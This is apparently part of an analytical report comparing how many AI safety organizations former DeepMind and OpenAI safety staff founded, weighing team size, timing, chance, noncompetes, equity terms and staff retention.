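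Resolution launched in 2026 as Sequent, but had to change its name within two weeks because a former colleague of the founders had launched a company called Sequent about a month earlier. The new name suits a group that wants more mathematics in AI safety, because it refers to both a method of generating proofs in logic and a technique in geometry for turning an awkward shape into one that is easier to study.

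Resolution's founders object to how the big companies make their models safe. A company trains a model, tests it, finds bad behaviour and trains it again until the tests look better. This can work well in the situations the company has tested, but it gives no principled reason to expect the same good behaviour in situations the company could not test, such as a task that runs for months in the real world. With a superintelligent system, the first serious failure might be impossible to correct, so the founders want grounds for confidence before anybody trains one.

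It hopes to get them in two ways. The first is a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn. Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, has been working on this at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The theory connects how a network learns with the geometry of all the solutions it could settle on. If researchers understood how networks learn well enough, they might be able to rule out some kinds of bad outcome by examining a model's training data and method.

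The second is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training goes on for long enough with enough data. Such a proof could be about debate, a method Irving has worked on for years, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges who won. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so that training the systems to win would also train them to be honest. Theorists can treat debate as a game and study how the two sides would play at the point where neither could do better by changing its strategy. But a real training run might never reach that point, and then a proof about the ideal game would give little assurance about the actual model. The founders hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training methods as close to those assumptions as they can. They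 do not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves.

The founders think these two lines of work depend on each other. Learning theory might show when in training a model is easiest to influence, and research on oversight might show what to teach it then. Researchers in separate organizations might exchange such ideas twice a year, which is very slow if superintelligence is only a few years away. This is the main argument for one big organization, with a head office in Berkeley and some people working remotely from London and Melbourne. Research directors will run their own groups with a good deal of freedom and report to Irving.

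The plan also depends on AI doing much of the research. Since late 2025, AI systems have become good enough at programming to run experiments, and more recently they have settled some open questions in mathematics. Resolution wants to use them for alignment research at a scale that small nonprofits could not afford, and most of its grant from Coefficient Giving would be useful for this. The danger is that an AI system will produce a lot of plausible research with mistakes that nobody notices. Theory gives some protection because the founders can check a result against both a proof and an experiment, but they say they are not confident that this will work in time.

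A team that joined Resolution also had reservations. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* says that the team, which studies the basic theory of what an agent is and how it makes decisions, was not endorsing everything else at Resolution by joining. One member guessed that Resolution would avoid automation research that could also make AI more capable in general. New colleagues rarely announce their reservations on arrival, and the team's openness suggests that Irving meant it when he offered his research groups independence.

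The founders could have joined one of the big AI companies, where they would have had the newest models, good security and a close view of how those models are trained. They gave two reasons for staying out. First, their research might find only obstacles, in which case "we might need to yell", and that is easier from outside. Second, they thought safety research at the companies had settled on too few ideas, nearly all experimental. A company might promise to let them pursue something different, but they thought urgent work on current models would probably draw them in anyway. They did not single out DeepMind, and Irving's complaint seems to be about the whole industry.

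Resolution is harder to classify as a DeepMind organization, because Irving is the only one of its seven founders with a known career at DeepMind. He, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from UK AISI, while Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Holness-Tofts had also co-founded LASR and Leaf earlier, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. One founder is enough under the rules, which also count Safe Superintelligence for OpenAI although one of its founders, Daniel Gross, had never worked at OpenAI. But someone who saw only the list of founders would more naturally call Resolution a spin-off of UK AISI and Timaeus.

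Irving also only loosely fits the rule about recent departures because of his time in government. UK AISI has existed only since 2023, so he had left DeepMind at most about three years before the launch. That is longer than the 15 months Brundage took to found AVERI, but much shorter than half a career.

### METR and the doubtful cases

Irving worked at OpenAI before DeepMind, while Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, worked at DeepMind first. METR's *Beth Barnes* records that she worked on scaling laws with DeepMind's chief scientist to forecast AI progress, and that she worked at OpenAI on ways to supervise and test models. AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) also says she worked at both companies. Since she went from OpenAI to ARC, where METR began, her time at DeepMind must have come before OpenAI.

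METR is therefore a mixed case, and by default it counts toward OpenAI. Crediting the earlier laboratory instead would move Resolution from DeepMind to OpenAI, but it probably would not move METR to DeepMind, because it is doubtful that Barnes's job there counted as safety work. She was forecasting progress for a senior scientist, and there is no sign that she belonged to the safety team. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who also worked on scaling laws, count at OpenAI only because they left over safety.

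DeepMind's former ethics and policy staff include some possible founders, but Mantic is the only clear case. Verity Harding, who helped lead the ethics unit DeepMind launched in 2017, later founded Formation Advisory, a consultancy that advises clients on technology. The comparison excludes both her firm and Aschenbrenner's because neither builds, tests or studies AI systems.

Mustafa Suleyman is harder to classify. He co-founded DeepMind and often spoke for it on ethics, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a chatbot. This count leaves Inflection out because his main job at DeepMind was putting its research to practical use, and he had moved to Google more than two years before he started Inflection. A broader count could include Inflection as a company founded by a former leader, and could include Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI on the same grounds. Adding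 both would not change the difference between the two totals.

### Where the others went

Some of the best-known people to leave DeepMind's safety staff, including Jan Leike and Richard Ngo, went to OpenAI. In the early years of both laboratories, OpenAI could hire people like them, who already knew how to do alignment research from working at DeepMind.

By 2026 safety researchers at DeepMind had many more choices. Josh Engels, who had enjoyed his job on the AGI safety team, left that August to join METR after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Indian Express (2026) quotes him as saying there was "a terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years. He was especially worried about AI systems that help to build their successors, because nobody knows how to ensure that each new system still does what people intend. At METR he planned to study how bad behaviour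 arises during training, whether present safety measures are good enough and whether researchers are on course to solve alignment.

Bilal Chughtai, who worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, announced his resignation two days after Engels posted about his own. He feared that AI could kill everyone but was still optimistic that people could avoid this. According to his LinkedIn profile, he went to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people from different fields in AI safety (Wu, 2026, *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*). He wanted his next job to help more people work on preventing an AI catastrophe (DNA India, 2026). This could be a sensible choice for someone who thinks time is short, because a good teacher might bring dozens of people into the field instead of adding only one researcher's work.

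Others went into government or academia. The most prominent example in government is Irving, who spent years at UK AISI. Harding went to Cambridge University to direct a project on AI and geopolitics. Jain would have become an independent researcher if Coefficient Giving had simply paid his expenses.

Several more people left in 2026 because of Google's contracts with the American military. Alex Turner, who had worked on safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* describes the October departures of Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Neither seems to have been on a safety team, but Kirsch said Google's oversight was too weak to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. His reason for leaving arguably qualifies him under the broad definition.

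Most of the people listed here announced their departures or have biographies published by their new employers. Kokotajlo estimated how many AGI safety staff had left OpenAI, but no similar estimate is known for DeepMind. People who quietly moved to a university or another team at Google are probably missing, so the list cannot show what share of those who left founded something.

Former OpenAI staff had built some of the organizations where former DeepMind staff ended up, since Leike works at Anthropic and Engels at METR. These organizations gave people leaving DeepMind an alternative to founding their own, as they did for people leaving OpenAI.

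## How large is the gap once team size, time and double counting are allowed for?

Under the broad definition of safety staff, people from OpenAI founded six organizations and people from DeepMind founded four. Under the narrow definition, which covers only members of official safety teams, the counts are four and three. Both gaps are smaller than Anthropic's fame might suggest, and DeepMind has been catching up since 2024.

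### Counts under different rules

| Rule | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 | 3 |
| Narrow, ARC and METR as one organization | 3 | 3 |
| Broad | 6 | 4 |
| Broad, Resolution credited to both laboratories | 7 | 4 |
| Broad, Resolution and METR credited to both | 7 | 5 |

The narrow rule shrinks the gap more than the other main rules do, because it removes the AI Futures Project and AVERI from OpenAI's count but only Mantic from DeepMind's. If METR also counts as a reorganization of ARC rather than a new organization, the two laboratories tie. Including Thinking Machines Lab, the borderline case, would add one to OpenAI's total.

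The gap widens if an organization counts for both laboratories when its founder worked at both. Tom Reed, writing up a podcast interview with Geoffrey Irving, describes him as a former safety researcher at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Irving's organization, Resolution, therefore adds one to OpenAI's total but leaves DeepMind's unchanged, because it was already counted there. DeepMind could gain METR in the same way, but only if Beth Barnes's forecasting job at DeepMind was safety work, which is doubtful.

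### The count by year

| Year | From OpenAI | From DeepMind | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic, ARC | None | 2–0 |
| 2022 | None | None | 2–0 |
| 2023 | METR | None | 3–0 |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, AI Futures Project | Goodfire, Mantic | 5–2 |
| 2025 | None | None | 5–2 |
| 2026 | AVERI | Sampura, Resolution | 6–4 |

OpenAI's whole lead on the broad count comes from the years before 2024. Since then, DeepMind's former staff have founded four organizations and OpenAI's have founded three. On the narrow count, DeepMind's have founded three and OpenAI's one. Including Thinking Machines Lab would raise OpenAI's broad count for those years to four, so the evidence is too weak to say that DeepMind has overtaken OpenAI. But an explanation of the gap has to account for the timing. A permanent feature of DeepMind, such as its location, cannot by itself explain why its safety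 staff founded nothing for years and then founded four organizations in three years.

Dating each organization by when its founder left the laboratory makes the change look sharper. None of DeepMind's four organizations seems to have a founder who left before 2023. The most recent OpenAI departure that led to a new organization was Miles Brundage's, in October 2024.

### How many people could have founded something?

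Other things being equal, a laboratory with twice as many safety researchers should produce about twice as many founders. Counting founders per staff-year adjusts for this. A staff-year is one person working for a year, or two people working for six months each.

Neither company regularly publishes a count of its safety staff, so the best figures come from people who worked there. Rohin Shah, one of the leaders of DeepMind's AGI safety team, said in August 2024 that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible for the team's size, depending on whom one counted. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which implies about 22 to 36 members at the start of 2024 and 16 to 26 a year earlier.

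Daniel Kokotajlo estimated to Goldman that OpenAI's group shrank from about 30 people to about 16 over roughly the same months of 2024. The two groups were therefore about the same size at the start of the year, and by August DeepMind's was two or three times as large. If both changed at a steady pace, DeepMind's team worked 17 to 29 staff-years over those eight months and OpenAI's about 15, which would make DeepMind's share of the total between 53% and 65%.

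A figure for the whole period since 2016 takes more guesswork. If DeepMind's team grew steadily from three people at the start of 2016 to its size at the start of 2023, and has stayed at its August 2024 size since then, it would have accumulated roughly 170 to 275 staff-years by November 2026. OpenAI's team would have accumulated about 130 if it also started with three people, had the seven members of the Reflection team at the end of 2020, reached 30 at the start of 2024, then fell to 16 and stayed there.

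On these numbers, DeepMind's technical teams produced one organization per 55 to 90 staff-years, and OpenAI's produced one per 33. OpenAI's staff-year total is probably too low, because Reflection was only one of several groups doing safety work in 2020 and OpenAI may well have rebuilt its teams after 2024. Doubling that total would lower OpenAI's rate to one organization per 66 staff-years, which is within DeepMind's range. DeepMind's share of the combined staff-years could plausibly be between a half and two thirds.

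The newer figures use much wider definitions. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He included the teams that build guardrails for current products and write the rules for how models should behave. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, used LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles to estimate that four companies had 373 safety staff. Anthropic had 119 of them, which leaves 254 for OpenAI, DeepMind and Musk's AI company, xAI.

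Subtracting Kolter's 200 from those 254 would leave 54 people for DeepMind and xAI together. This can't be right, since the responsibility team that Google moved out of DeepMind had about 90 members. Glass.ai and Kolter must have been counting different things. Glass.ai even counted temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all still said its numbers were too low, but none of them offered better ones.

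Even a good headcount of safety staff for 2026 would be hard to compare with one for 2024. Shah and Farquhar report that work on dangerous capabilities at Google has spread from the safety team to many others. The Next Web describes OpenAI bringing safety into its research organization. DeepMind's team may also have grown more slowly recently, since it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the summary of Wiblin's podcast interview with Shah.

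### Leaving and founding

A low number of foundings per staff-year can mean that few people leave, or that the people who leave seldom start anything. The two rates multiply:

foundings per staff-year = departures per staff-year × foundings per departure

A laboratory that kept nearly all its staff would produce few new organizations even if everyone who left was eager to start one.

By Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI's safety group shrank by about 14 people in 2024. Two of those who left, Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever, founded organizations that year, which is roughly one founding for every seven departures. If OpenAI hired replacements, more people left than the net figure shows, and the rate was somewhat lower.

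There is no such figure for DeepMind. The safety team's fast growth in 2023 and 2024 doesn't show how many people left, because a team can grow quickly while losing people.

If about 28 people left DeepMind, its four organizations amount to one founding for every seven departures, the same rate as OpenAI's in 2024. That many departures is believable over ten years for a technical team that reached 30 to 50 members, plus the governance researchers. If only 15 people left, they were nearly twice as likely to found something as those who left OpenAI in 2024, and the question would be why so many people stayed at DeepMind.

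### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose that a year of safety work at either laboratory was equally likely to lead to a new organization. Each founding would then be like the toss of a weighted coin. If D is the number of staff-years at DeepMind and O the number at OpenAI, the chance that any one founding comes from DeepMind is p = D / (D + O). The chance that DeepMind accounts for k or fewer of n foundings is:

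P(k or fewer) = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i foundings out of n. If the laboratories had equal staff-years, the chance that DeepMind's people would have founded four or fewer of the ten organizations in the broad count is 386/1024, or about 38%. For the narrow count, the chance of three or fewer out of seven is exactly 50%. If the broad count had instead been two out of ten, the chance of two or fewer would be 56/1024, or about 5.5%, which is just above the 5% level below which researchers often treat a result as evidence of a real difference.

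The picture changes if DeepMind had more staff.

| Count | Foundings from DeepMind | Chance if DeepMind had half the staff-years | Chance if it had two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 of 7 | 50% | 17% |
| Broad | 4 of 10 | 38% | 8% |
| Broad, Resolution credited only to OpenAI | 3 of 10 | 17% | 2% |
| Broad, up to the end of 2023 | 0 of 3 | 13% | 4% |

The table omits the rule that credits Resolution to both laboratories, because the formula cannot assign a single founding to both. Instead, it shows the result with Resolution credited only to OpenAI, which is the least favourable treatment for DeepMind.

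Team size makes more difference here than the choice between narrow and broad counts. If DeepMind had two thirds of the staff-years, it would be reasonable to suspect a real difference in founding rates, especially before 2024. But the two-thirds figure comes from the technical teams, so it best fits the narrow count, where the chance is still 17%. The broad counts would also require the number of policy and governance staff, and Kolter's figure of 200 suggests that OpenAI has many people on a wide definition.

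All these percentages also overstate the strength of the evidence, because the formula treats foundings as independent. OpenAI's were not, since Anthropic, ARC and METR all trace back to departures in the same winter. If those three count as one event, DeepMind's record up to the end of 2023 is zero out of one instead of zero out of three. With equal staff-years, the chance of such a record is 50% rather than 13%.

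Something similar happened in 2024, when Sutskever, Kokotajlo and Brundage all left OpenAI between April and October, while it was closing safety teams. The AGI Readiness team ended in October, when Brundage, who led it, resigned, according to The Next Web. Courthouse News reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, that she left at the end of the year after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams. These people may have reacted to the same events without coordinating their exits.

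If each of these waves counts as one event, OpenAI's six organizations come from two events, compared with four for DeepMind, whose organizations have no obvious common cause. This method undercounts OpenAI, because Sutskever and Brundage wanted very different things and could easily have founded nothing. Still, the data contain fewer than ten independent decisions, and perhaps as few as six.

There are two more reasons for caution. People noticed that DeepMind had produced few founders and then asked why, and a pattern chosen because it looks striking tends to look unlikely when tested afterwards. The list of DeepMind's organizations may also be incomplete, since a small nonprofit or start-up can get little press coverage for a year or more. One more DeepMind organization would make the broad count five out of eleven, and if the two labs had equal staff-years, the chance of DeepMind having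 five or fewer would be 50%.

The evidence that DeepMind's safety staff founded organizations at a lower rate than OpenAI's is weak, at least for the whole period up to 2026. The evidence that they started founding them later is better, although it rests on three early organizations with closely connected origins.

### Comparing by size

The gap looks very different when measured in money. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which made the company worth $1.8 trillion including options and other claims on shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion for the same day, apparently because that figure covers only existing shares. Business Standard reports that Anthropic raised about $107 billion in total, including $26 billion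 from a private sale alongside the listing.

The four organizations from DeepMind have raised about $257 million in total. This figure includes only Goodfire's first two rounds and counts Resolution's grant and Sampura's pledges in full. Anthropic raised about 400 times as much in its listing and private sale alone. The gap remains large without Anthropic, since Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion to $8 billion, around 30 times the DeepMind total.

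Without those two companies, the largest organization among the nonprofits with published figures is Resolution, which comes from DeepMind's side. Irving also worked at OpenAI, however, so Resolution could partly be counted on that side too. Its grant of up to $160 million is more than 20 times what AVERI had raised at launch. Resolution hopes to employ the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, while AVERI budgeted for 14.

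Money is a poor measure of safety work because most of Anthropic's spending goes on computing power and infrastructure. Staff numbers are a little better, and they also put OpenAI ahead. Glass.ai counts 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic says that figure is much too low, but it already exceeds the most that Resolution plans to employ.

The difference in size therefore comes almost entirely from two companies whose founders set out to build very powerful AI themselves. None of the four organizations from DeepMind has tried to do that.

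## Did Google's contracts and pay hold people back?

A noncompete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, for a set time. Google uses noncompetes for some DeepMind staff in the UK, whereas California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce them. This could help explain why nobody from DeepMind's safety staff has founded a company like Anthropic, a direct competitor of the lab its founders left. Noncompetes are a weaker explanation for the shortage of nonprofits, because the longest ones reported at DeepMind last a year, while its safety staff founded nothing from 2016 to 2023.

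### How DeepMind's noncompetes work

DeepMind's noncompetes became widely known in spring 2025. On 26 March Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that every week somebody at DeepMind contacted him "in despair" about escaping their notice period and noncompete. He advised staff not to sign such contracts, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). De Freitas was not a neutral source, because he worked for a competitor and the same people were asking him for jobs.

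In April, Business Insider published former employees' accounts of Google's noncompetes. According to TechSpot's (2025) summary, their length depended on seniority and role. Researchers and engineers on important projects such as Gemini often faced six months, and senior researchers could face a year. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start until then. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes selectively.

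Some people went on garden leave, which means they remained employees on full pay but could not work anywhere else, even at a new charity. A noncompete, which is often confused with garden leave, applies after the job ends and covers only competitors, but in the UK it is usually unpaid. A founder with little money might well prefer six months of garden leave to six months of living on savings.

Edward Hughes, who left DeepMind to co-found the London AI start-up Inherent, had three months of garden leave, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). He compared waiting for new staff to buying a star striker who starts the season on the bench. Hughes was not one of the safety founders, and neither TechSpot nor TechRepublic says whether any of the people they describe worked on safety.

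The dates when the safety founders left suggest that noncompetes could have delayed them briefly, but not for long. Tom McGrath and Rishub Jain each had a new organization within a year of leaving, and any noncompete Geoffrey Irving had would have expired while he worked in government. A one-year delay could have moved an organization into the next year of the year-by-year count, but it could not have stopped someone who left in 2018 from founding one by 2023.

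### Would a noncompete cover a safety nonprofit?

Under English law, a noncompete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The clause must go no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information or customer relationships, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026). A court would consider the person's role, the length and breadth of the restriction, and whether a narrower one would be enough. The law sets no maximum length, but a court would probably accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025).

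On this test, Google would have a fairly strong case against a senior Gemini researcher who left to train a competing model. Its case would be much weaker against someone who founded a nonprofit like ARC, which does theoretical research and has no product. Google could argue that a safety researcher knows things about its unreleased models that competitors would like to learn, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement might protect those secrets well enough. An organization like METR would be harder to classify because it sells no AI model but works closely with Google's competitors, so the exact wording of the contract would matter a great deal.

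Employers sometimes relax a noncompete when the new job is in a different field. Greg Wilk, the chief technology officer of the energy start-up Fuse, had an 18-month noncompete from his previous job, but it was cut to six months of garden leave because he was changing industries. A researcher who wanted to found a safety nonprofit could make a similar case to Google.

But a noncompete can deter people even if no court would enforce it. The Department for Business and Trade cites a YouGov survey in which about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely or very likely to enforce theirs. The loser in an English court also generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Irish Times reports that Jump Trading sued Damien Couture, a London trader, in 2023 when he left to join a competitor. He had already served 12 months' notice, and Jump wanted him to wait up to another year. Couture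 settled and kept his new job, but only after spending almost £1 million on lawyers, a sum few people starting a nonprofit could risk.

Founders in California don't face the same problem because employers there cannot enforce noncompetes, though some still put them in contracts. TechRepublic reports that in 2023 the state extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Some DeepMind researchers in London considered moving to California to get around their noncompetes. Moving might not have freed them completely, since an employer might still try to enforce a British contract in a British court.

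The difference would have mattered most to a group like Anthropic's founders, who could leave OpenAI and compete with it immediately. Seven people leaving DeepMind to do the same might have had restrictions of different lengths, some six months and others a year, and so would have become free at different times. Goodwin Procter adds that English courts may sometimes accept keeping an important group of staff together as a legitimate interest. An employer would therefore have more grounds to resist a group leaving for a competitor than one theorist leaving for a nonprofit.

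Noncompetes did not rule out such companies altogether. David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion from investors, as Nolan reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). A year's delay is a minor problem for someone investors want this badly, but it would be a bigger obstacle for a less famous researcher, whose investors might lose interest.

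### Plans to change the law

British governments have considered limiting noncompetes since 2016 but have never passed a law to do so, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026). In 2023 the Conservative government announced a limit of three months, but it lost power the next year without introducing it. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on options including a total ban, a time limit and a ban for people below a certain salary.

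Noncompetes came up again in September 2026, when Hughes's company, Inherent, coordinated a letter from tech founders and investors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 9 October Burnham promised a law to ensure noncompetes were "no longer a barrier to hiring" for start-ups, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026). He also objected to people being left unpaid while they waited out a noncompete, although the working paper had not asked about compulsory pay.

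The Budget repeated the promise but added almost no detail. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists questions the government had not settled, including whether to choose a ban, a time limit or a salary threshold, and whether the law would cover existing contracts. Goodwin Procter wrote on 30 November that the government would consult again before setting out its position in early 2027. Until Parliament passes a new law, the reasonableness test still applies to DeepMind's contracts.

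Of these options, a ban below a salary threshold would probably do nothing for AI researchers, because they are well paid. Australia, for example, proposes a threshold of about £85,000. A three-month limit would halve the six-month restriction that DeepMind reportedly often uses, but Google could respond with longer notice periods and more garden leave. The founders' letter also asked for limits on both.

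### Do noncompetes reduce the number of new organizations?

There is good evidence that noncompetes keep people in their jobs. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that enforcement reduced movement between employers. They used differences-in-differences, comparing the change in how often people switched jobs in Michigan with the change over the same period in places where the law had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere, such as a recession. They also allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated Michigan's economy.

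The study closest to the question of founding is *Noncompete Covenants*, in which Samila and Sorenson followed American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. Increases in an area's supply of venture capital led to more new firms, patents and jobs in states that restricted noncompetes than in states that enforced them. Investors might have put money where promising firms were already appearing, so Samila and Sorenson used the returns on endowments to isolate changes in funding that did not depend on local prospects. Their result suggests that noncompetes do the most damage when money is available for new organizations, because people who could use it can't leave.

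A more recent experiment, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr's *Clause and Effect*, measured the effect of the noncompete itself. Two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, with random variation in the pay, whether the contract had a noncompete, how long it lasted and how noticeable it was. Removing the noncompete raised movement between the two competing firms by 30–57%. It caused no measurable leak of information, though protecting information is one of the main reasons employers give for noncompetes. Many workers seemed not to know about the clause until the firms contacted them after the job had ended.

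These figures are a poor guide to how many organizations DeepMind's safety researchers would have founded without noncompetes. A 30–57% increase would raise DeepMind's count from four to five or six, nearly or completely closing the gap with OpenAI's six. But taking another short contract is much easier than founding an organization, and a freelance recruiter has little in common with a senior AI researcher. Some of DeepMind's safety staff may also have had no noncompete, or may have wanted to found something their noncompete did not cover.

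Estimates for the whole economy are far smaller. The Department for Business and Trade cites a US Federal Trade Commission calculation that a national ban on noncompetes would create 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%. An increase that small would not add even one organization to DeepMind's four. The figure averages over many founders who never had a noncompete, so the effect on people who did must be larger, but it still gives reason to doubt that contracts explain the whole difference between DeepMind and OpenAI.

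Noncompetes also affect who a founder can hire. The Department cites evidence that stricter enforcement makes people in knowledge-intensive jobs less likely to join young start-ups. Jacomo Corbo, founder of the start-up PhysicsX, told The Irish Times that he was negotiating over a new employee's 15-month noncompete and was thinking about hiring more in the United States. A safety organization in London that needed experienced people from DeepMind could have the same difficulty, even if its founder wasn't bound by a noncompete.

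None of this research explains the timing. Google was still defending its noncompetes in April 2025. Former DeepMind staff had founded Goodfire and Mantic before then, and they founded Sampura and Resolution afterwards. If the clauses stopped people before 2024, something else must have become strong enough to overcome them.

### Pay and shares

Google's shares trade on the stock market, so DeepMind staff can sell theirs once they vest, meaning the employee has worked long enough to own them. OpenAI was private throughout the years when its safety staff founded their organizations, so its employees generally could sell their equity only when the company arranged a sale.

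This difference could have made it easier or harder for DeepMind researchers to found organizations. They could sell shares and live on the money while setting up a nonprofit, which should have given them an advantage over OpenAI researchers, who might have had valuable shares they couldn't sell. But regular payments in shares that are easy to sell also make a job comfortable, and anyone who leaves gives up their unvested shares. OpenAI employees had unvested shares too, but could have been less sure what those shares would be worth.

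Rising share prices elsewhere gave people another reason to leave DeepMind. Current and former staff told Nolan that colleagues had left partly for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed on the stock market. Somebody who left for these reasons would probably join one of those companies, because founding a nonprofit would offer nothing similar.

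### Restrictions on criticism

OpenAI put unusually harsh pressure on people who left. In May 2024 Vox revealed that it asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, as IT Brew's *Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs* (2024) explains. Employees had already earned this equity, and it could be worth a great deal to those who had worked there for a long time.

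OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if somebody refused to sign. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the terms and should have. The company promised to stop using the threat.

OpenAI's agreement restricted what people could say, and nothing in IT Brew's account suggests that it prevented them from starting a competitor. It should still have discouraged certain kinds of organization, because it is hard to run a nonprofit that assesses AI companies if criticizing one of them could cost the founder their savings. Beth Barnes nevertheless set up METR, which became independent in 2023, before OpenAI dropped the threat. Anthropic and ARC were founded even earlier. The terms each founder signed are not public, and OpenAI may not have used the same agreement in 2021. But OpenAI put more financial pressure on people who left than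 DeepMind is known to have done, and those people still founded more organizations.

DeepMind also had a lifetime ban on criticism. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who had resigned over Google's military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Some current staff in the UK then checked their contracts and found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also said it had removed the post-employment restriction from the terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change, and current staff are calling for the restriction to be removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

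British law cancels any such clause insofar as it would stop a protected disclosure, which is roughly a whistleblower's report of a crime, a legal breach or a danger to health and safety. That might not protect someone who publishes a poor grade for Google's safety policies, so the clause might have mattered more than a noncompete to a DeepMind researcher who wanted to start something like METR or AVERI. None of the four organizations from DeepMind mainly scrutinizes AI companies from outside, which weakly suggests that the clause had an effect. But with only four, this could easily be chance, and OpenAI's version of the same restriction did not prevent METR.

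### Did DeepMind keep its staff for longer?

If contracts and pay held people at DeepMind, fewer of them should have left. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, gave Nolan figures that allow a rough test. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for research and advanced engineering for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, OpenAI had 5.7 hires per departure and Anthropic had 22.

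These ratios do not directly measure retention, because a company can improve its ratio just by hiring more people. Growth in headcount helps to separate the two. If a company makes r hires for each departure and its staff grows by a fraction g in a year, then:

departures in the year ÷ staff at the start of the year = g ÷ (r − 1)

Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022, so combining them with ratios from particular dates gives only a rough picture.

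| Company and date of ratio | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth | Implied departures per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2023 | 12 | 27% | 2–3 |
| DeepMind, 2026 | 2 | 27% | 27 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.7 | 97% | 21 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 22 | 152% | 7 |

DeepMind's 2026 figure is probably too high, since its growth may have slowed. If its staff now grows by 15% a year, the figure would be 15 departures per 100 staff. The 2023 figure may be too low. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain that April, and if Zeki recorded some of Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the ratio of 12 would be inflated. Even with generous allowances for both problems, people seem to have left DeepMind much more often in 2026 than in 2023.

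This seems at first to fit the history of the safety founders well. Few people left DeepMind in the early years, so few founded anything, and when more people left, new organizations appeared. At an annual departure rate of 2–3%, a safety team of 16 to 26 people, its estimated size at the start of 2023, would lose about one person every two years.

But the safety staff don't seem to have followed that pattern. McGrath and Toby Shevlane had left by 2024, and Irving probably had too. Jan Leike and Richard Ngo had moved to OpenAI even earlier. Of the people behind the four organizations, only Jain is known to have left after the ratio had fallen far. The rise in departures may lead to more safety organizations in the next few years, but it can't have produced most of the existing ones.

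Zeki's data is also limited because it draws on public information about 20,900 technical workers at ten companies and has no separate figures for safety staff. It leaves out managers and executives, so it might miss senior people who lead teams and then found organizations. The ratios cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including people in California whom a noncompete could not bind.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three compete directly with Google, so these are the moves its noncompetes are meant to prevent or delay. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind's more research-minded staff were also starting companies and taking friends with them.

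## Did London, or distance from funders, make founding harder?

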